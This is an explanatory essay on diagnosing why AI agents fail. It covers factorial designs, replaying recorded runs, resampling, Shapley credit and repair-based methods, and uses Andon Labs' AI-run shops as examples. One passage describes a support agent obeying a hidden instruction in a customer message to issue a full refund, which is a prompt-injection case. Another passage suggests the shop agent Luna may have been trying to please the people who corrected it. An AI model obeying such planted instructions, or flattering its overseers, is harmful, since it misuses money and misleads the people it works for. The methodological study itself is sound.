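A simulation can test 16 versions of a shop without customers comparing them, which a real office could not do. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs runs its simulated vending business hundreds of times. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104, so five runs of each of 16 combinations would cost about $8,300, and testing half the combinations would cost half as much. Each change's average effect would be estimated from 40 runs with the change and 40 without it in the full design, or 20 and 20 in the half design.

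### Factorial experiments on agents

Some of the experiments described earlier already have this form. In the simulated phone company, Barres and colleagues combined two versions of the company's policy with three ways of working. The more detailed policy helped slightly with two of the ways of working but made results worse with the third. This is an interaction, so testing the policy with only one way of working would have been misleading.

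Andon Labs' results for two Claude models at two reasoning settings also form a 2 by 2 table. More reasoning raised the average balance for Opus 4.7 and lowered it for Opus 4.8, and the difference between these two effects, the interaction, is roughly $5,800. If each of the four averages has a standard error of about $1,200, the interaction is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether more reasoning helps or harms an agent in this business therefore depends on the model.

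Nobody appears to have published a factorial experiment on a mistake like Claudius's that varies both whether the cost is shown and whether the role is obliging or strict, so we can't yet say whether the invented interaction resembles the real one.

### The later shops

Andon Labs has put agents in charge of several more businesses, few of which offer a useful comparison. By August 2025, its seven vending machines had used six different models, but they served customers in different offices, so a difference in profits could come from the customers or from the model.

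The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes a test that came closer to changing only the model. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received the same starting prompt, a budget of $20 and full control of a station. The stations turned out very differently, but since each model ran only one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model. A second Claude station might have differed from the first as much as the Grok station did. Early chance differences can also grow over six months, because each agent builds on what it has already broadcast.

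Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, appears to have no comparison arm. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Soon after the shop opened, co-founder Lukas Petersson told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that the firm would switch to better models as they came out. That makes sense for a business, but a later improvement will again be hard to attribute to the model, because staff, stock and customers will have changed too.

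By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The SFGate reporter doubted that the experiment was set up to yield proper results. The balance alone doesn't show that Luna manages badly, since a new shop has to pay for its fittings and first stock, and a human manager might also have lost money there. There is no similar shop run by a human or another model to compare Luna's results with.

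The human staff also affect the results. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. A sensible clerk can keep such mistakes from doing damage, so good results may be due as much to him as to Luna.

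One incident did include something like an intervention. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had given the employee warnings and arranged extra training but taken no further action. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the firm reviewed the decision and carried it out.

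According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna recommended a formal warning after a staff member prompted it to review the forgotten employee handbook. It agreed to a dismissal only after the staff member told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. Luna had once had both pieces of information, so losing them is a good explanation for its inaction. But, as with the onion contract, the agent may only have been trying to please the people who corrected it. In a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event" in which it had to remind Luna to act.

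Andon Labs observed a single sequence, in which Luna was reminded of the handbook and then also of the earlier warnings. We therefore don't know whether the warnings alone would have led to the dismissal, or what Luna would have recommended if asked about the employee without any reminder. To find out, a researcher would have to return several copies of Luna to the moment before the first reminder and use a 2 by 2 design, reminding some copies of neither, some of the handbook, some of the warnings, and some of both.

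## Replaying a failed run from the point of error

In a replay, the researcher restores a recorded run at a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue, repeating this often enough to compare failure rates. For example, a researcher could return copies of Luna to the moment before its first reminder.

A fresh run starts from the beginning and produces a different history each time. A fresh copy of Claudius might never receive a request for a tungsten cube, or might receive it after a different month of discounts and complaints. If it then sets a sensible price, the change may have helped, or the situation that led to the mistake may not have come up. In a replay, every copy has the same history, stock and bank balance and faces the same customer, so any difference in what the copies do comes from the change or from chance. However, the result applies only to that moment in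 that run.

Replay also requires surroundings that the researcher can restore. Anthropic, for example, could not have undone its staff's interest in tungsten before a rerun. Researchers have therefore mostly used replay on programming tasks, mathematics problems and web searches.

### The chance of success at each step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* describes a careful version of the procedure. The researchers recorded two coding agents working on 150 bug reports from real software, then replayed 47 failed runs of one agent and 60 of the other. For each run, they took these steps:

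1. They started a clean copy of the software and repeated the agent's recorded commands in order.
2. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the recording, and discarded the run at the first mismatch.
3. At chosen steps, they saved the state, gave the agent its messages up to that point, and let it continue at least eight times.
4. They ran the task's own tests on each result.

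The share of continuations that succeed from a given step estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. In a failed run, this chance starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, and the steps where it falls are the ones that caused the failure. Suppose 50% of the copies restored just before Claudius quotes a price go on to sell the cube at a profit, but only 10% of those restored just after the quote do. The quote then accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 80%.

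The method requires many continuations, an average of 331 per run for the first agent. The 100-step limit on each agent is also a confound. A copy restored at step 80 has only 20 steps left, so its chance of success may fall just because it is running out of steps. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated some continuations with the full 100 steps.

The agent's chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the steps that AI judges had labelled as the mistake. The researchers also calculated the effect of abandoning a failing run and starting the task again with the remaining steps. Restarting at the point identified from the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

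### Resampling a decision

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the example of a customer support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves when the agent issues the refund, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. To find such a step, Shah's software can make five kinds of change:

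- resample the step, which means letting the same model decide again with nothing changed;
- replace the agent's action, for example by making Claudius quote $90;
- replace an observation, such as the result of a price search;
- edit the history that the agent sees;
- switch to another model from that step on.

The last three correspond to supplying a fact, changing the memory and using a stronger model. Replacing the action can show whether the quote affected the outcome, but not why Claudius chose it.

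Shah's method for finding the responsible step is based on resampling. If Claudius made a loss in the original run but makes one in only 60% of runs after its quote is resampled, the quote had an effect of 40 percentage points. However, when a step is resampled, the agent also makes every later decision again. Resampling a harmless greeting before the quote would therefore also reduce the share of runs that make a loss to about 60%, because Claudius would quote a new price too.

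Shah's solution is to choose the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect. If resampling the greeting or the quote helps but resampling the later order confirmation does not, the quote is the point of commitment. The answer can depend on the number of replays, because more replays may make a small effect at a later step detectable.

Resampling finds only decisions that could have gone differently by chance. If Claudius never had the cost and quotes a low price every time, deciding again changes nothing, so no step appears responsible. The same happens when a disposition is strong enough to produce the same answer in every run. Finding these stable causes requires one of the other changes.

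### Sharing the credit between steps

Some failures happen only when two errors occur together. Suppose Claudius loses money only if it quotes too low a price and then fails to check the invoice before confirming the order. Shah divides the responsibility for such failures with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of adding each one.

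Shah tested this on an artificial model of a run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each step, when resampled, goes wrong again 30% of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The run fails every time if both steps stay as they were, 30% of the time if only one does, and 9% of the time if neither does. The credit for the first step is the average of what it adds when the other step is resampled and when it is not:

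**credit = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = ½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455**

The second step gets the same. Shah's software estimated 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second, and about zero for a third step that played no part. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. The first value is higher because the agent also decides the second step again after the first is resampled. Together they add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect. The point-of-commitment rule would choose only the second step, although the failure needed both.

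The same averaging works for changes to a shop. In the earlier invented example, the Shapley value is 22.5 points for showing the cost and 27.5 for the stricter role, which add up to the full 50. This division is consistent, but an operator who can make only one change should still look at what each does alone.

The other validation used a three-step model in which only the middle step mattered, and the software found that step. Shah rightly argues that any such method needs testing where the answer is known, but both tests used artificial models in which Shah had planted the cause. They show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds the cause of a real agent's mistake. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects, so the method could not safely replay an agent that orders actual cubes.

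### Failures from the outset

Some failed runs have no point of error. In the coding experiment, the first agent tried each of the 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Its chance of solving those 28 was close to zero before it started.

*Before the Fall* introduces a test for this, based on minimal failing prefixes. A prefix is the part of a run up to some step, and a minimal failing prefix is the shortest one that makes failure clearly more likely. To look for one, the test compares how often the agent fails when it continues from a prefix with how often it fails when it starts from the beginning. The researchers built 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and email, and inventory, and ran local Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on them. The table shows how they classified two sets of failed runs.

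| | Natural failures | Failures with an inserted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure began midway | 13 | 7 |
| Agent already failed from the start | 5 | 20 |
| Replays gave unstable results | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

About half of the natural failures began midway, although with only 25 runs the 95% interval is roughly 32% to 72%. In 50 other runs, the researchers inserted a fault that altered the agent's evidence, its memory or the details of a tool call. Replay identified a turning point in only seven of these. In 20 others, the agent usually failed even without the fault, so the fault was not needed to explain the failure.

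This distinction helps narrow the cause of a mistake like Claudius's. If copies restored to the shop's first day sell a cube at a loss as soon as somebody asks for one, the cause was there from the start, in the model, the instructions or facts the instructions left out. If they price the cube correctly on the first day but wrongly on the thirtieth, the cause arose during the run. Claudius may have lost a fact or started copying its own earlier discounts.

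### Replacing one step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step by trying to correct it. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the software works out what would have followed from each. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for four kinds of task, with a model chosen for each.

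| Test set | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| Total | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

These figures probably overstate how often one wrong step caused the failure. For the two web research sets, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict the outcome of each correction instead of running the agent again. When they checked 30 repairs from each set by hand, about 9% and 14% of the predicted successes were wrong. The paper is inconsistent about whether the mathematics results came from real runs or predictions. Its MBPP figures also don't add up, since it lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.

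The program that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard fell by 21 percentage points. If that drop is from the 21.9% in the table, almost no repairs remain. Like the oracle plan in the phone company experiment, a correction written with knowledge of the answer can supply both the missing fact and the missing reasoning.

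The scoring rule is also lenient, because a run counts as repairable if any one correction succeeds. The method tests every step except the last, so a ten-step run gets up to 27 corrections. If each correction independently had a 3% chance of a false success, 56% of runs given all 27 would appear repairable (1 − 0.97²⁷).

The agent's output format also helps explain the mathematics result. Bonagiri and colleagues required the agent to write its work in a structured format so that each step could be replaced, which reduced its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The agent failed on 330 problems with this format and 157 without it. CausalFlow repaired 173 of the 330 failures, leaving 157, so it only brought accuracy back to what it was without the format.

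### Testing a diagnosis

In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a suspected error and write a repair specific to that diagnosis. They replay the run with the repair and use the outcome to revise their judgement of which step was at fault. They report that, on all four of their benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than the other methods using the same AI auditor, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

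In Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message added to the recorded conversation. Lin and colleagues included two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. If an empty message rescues the run as often as the diagnosis does, the interruption or a second chance was enough to fix it. If the right repair works equally well at the wrong step, the diagnosis may be correct, but the replay doesn't show where the error occurred.

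However, Lin and colleagues ran the repairs at a temperature of 0 and the controls at 0.2, so the two also differed in how much randomness went into the model's choices. Using the same temperature for both would remove this confound.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnoses on teams of agents that search the web or solve mathematics problems. In each team, one agent makes the plan and gives the others instructions. When the plan fails, that agent makes a new one, so a single run can contain several attempts. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or an instruction. The team then runs three times from the point of the change.

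Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as supported if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents carried out the new instruction but made little or no progress, and usually as inconclusive if the agents did not carry it out. The table gives the results for the web tasks.

| Test set | Attempts edited | Success rate of continuations | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
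|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. Ma and colleagues' system told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the team of agents failed again. A judge reading only the transcript could have made the same diagnosis, and nothing would have shown that it was wrong.

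The supported diagnoses need a comparison with unchanged replays. If a failed run would succeed 20% of the time when replayed without an edit, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least twice in three tries. This matters more on easy tasks, where a failure is more likely to be bad luck. The team had solved only 3 of the 29 mixed GAIA tasks on its first try, but 19 of the 45 easy ones. It had solved all but 214 of a set of 2,400 mathematics problems, so the 49% success rate after edits on that set could include many runs that would have succeeded on a second try without an edit.

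Ma and colleagues also tested two other ways of correcting failed runs on the mixed GAIA tasks. In one, the model criticised and revised its final answer. The other added the criticism to the conversation and had the team work for another round. Neither method corrected any of the 26 failed runs. This makes luck a less likely explanation for DoVer's successes on that set, although DoVer intervened in the middle of a run and the other two methods intervened at the end.

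### Several repairs for one failure

Ma and colleagues found runs that any one of several edits could rescue. They do not say how many such runs there were, but their review of the GAIA cases in the Who&When benchmark suggests why this happens. In one case, the team of agents made four attempts to find information on a website. It first scrolled through the page, then tried a calendar that had no way to select the year. Each attempt failed for a different reason, and success in any one of them would have saved the run.

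When correcting any one of several errors would have made the run succeed, the benchmark labels the earliest as decisive. This is only a convention, and the earliest error may not have contributed more to the failure than the others.

Claudius's sale could have the same structure. Someone could have shown it the cost before it quoted a price, reminded it to check the invoice before it confirmed the order, or told it to cancel an order that would lose money. If each of these changes alone would have prevented the loss, the loss happened only because all three were missing. A researcher who stopped at the first change that worked would blame either a missing fact or a failure to check, depending on whether they tried the cost or the invoice first.

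A successful repair does not rule out other causes. Even after one works, the researcher has to try every candidate repair from the same restored point, alone and in combination, and report how often each succeeds.

The operator can choose between several available repairs on practical grounds. Cancelling the order saves one sale, but showing the cost might also prevent the next forty bad sales. The operator would have to test each repair on other failed runs to find out.

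### From the repair to the kind of cause

These methods mainly locate the step where a run went wrong. They could also help identify the kind of cause if the researcher kept the step the same and varied the repair. The table shows four repairs a researcher could make just before Claudius answers a request for a cube.

| Repair | What success suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder: "Check what the item cost before you reply" | Claudius could get the cost but did not think to look | It took the reminder as disapproval of the sale |
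| A fact: "The cube cost $60" | The cost was missing or lost | The figure also worked as a reminder |
| A rule: "Do not sell anything below cost" | Claudius knew the cost but was willing to take a loss | It had not known that the operator objected to losses |
| More reasoning, with no added text | Claudius had not thought the sale through | It reconsidered whether to please the customer |

Because the repairs overlap, the researcher learns the most when the one that adds the least succeeds. If the reminder alone stops the bad sales, the researcher learns little more from seeing the fact and the rule stop them too. If the reminder fails and the fact works, Claudius probably had no way to get the figure, or did not use the one it had.

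None of these methods includes that inference. Ma and colleagues distinguish edits to plans from edits to instructions, but an edited instruction may clarify the goal, correct a detail or supply missing context, so one category can contain several of the repairs in the table. Bonagiri and colleagues group the responsible steps by the skill involved, such as arithmetic or writing a search query. They also suggest that repairs often failed on SealQA Hard because the agent had not retrieved the necessary information. This is close to diagnosing a missing fact, but they inferred it from the failed repairs and did not test it by supplying the information.

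The nearest example is a follow-up by Ma and colleagues. In some inconclusive cases, the web-browsing agent could not follow its edited instructions because it had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not read PDF files. After they added the command and improved the PDF handling, edited instructions rescued three runs that had still failed before. The repair thus revealed another kind of cause, a capability missing from the scaffold. Replaying the runs with the new tools and the original instructions would show whether the tools alone were enough.

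### Errors with a known cause

To check whether the type of repair reveals the cause, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. The largest source of these is Who&When Pro, the collection of successful runs that its creators spoiled by inserting an error. *ReCast* reports that the runs in Who&When Pro come from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks and include text, images and video. The 18 types of inserted error cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination.

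Its creators argue that regenerating the whole run, as some earlier projects did, could also change the part before the error. They give no figure for how often that happens, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp.

A researcher could try a reminder, a fact, a rule and extra reasoning as repairs for each of these runs and see whether the best repair depends on the type of error. But an agent given an inserted reasoning error may itself reason well. For the question about Claudius, it would be better to introduce a possible cause and let the agent make its own mistake. The researcher could delete the cost from some runs, push it out of the context window in others, and strengthen the instruction to please customers in the rest.

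### Whether the restored run matches the original

A replay can mislead if the researcher has not restored everything that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model so that a model's randomness could not affect the results. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot of the environment, restored it in a new process, and compared what followed with the live run.

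The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuation still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

The difference came from the random numbers. A computer generates these in a fixed sequence that depends on the seed, and the snapshot did not record how far along the sequence the run had got. The new process started the sequence again from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 continuations matched the live run at both failure rates. Repeating the recorded commands from the start also worked in all 24 cases, because it used up the same random numbers.

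Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. The researcher therefore has to compare an unedited replay with the live run, or with a run rebuilt separately from the recorded commands. In a second environment, restoring the saved database files had no effect at first because the software was still using old data in memory, and it gave no error message.

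To find out what one change would have done to one particular run, a researcher needs an exact replay, which may be impossible when the model runs on an outside company's servers. Comparing failure rates over many replays requires only that random events be as likely in the restored runs as in the original.

In the test with random tool failures, the final grade never changed, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does. In the shop, such differences could easily change what Claudius does. If the price search fails in one copy of the run and works in another, Claudius may guess the cost of the cube in the first copy and read the correct figure in the second.

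Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement between replays and original runs in the papers on Causal Agent Replay, REFLECT, DoVer or Who&When Pro. Shah recommends reporting how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action, but gives no number. In the coding experiment in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the researchers checked every command against the recording, and 70 of the first agent's 94 runs passed. They discarded the others, whose output varied from one execution to the next. This kept the remaining replays faithful but limited the results to tasks with repeatable surroundings, which excludes a shop whose suppliers and customers answer differently each time.
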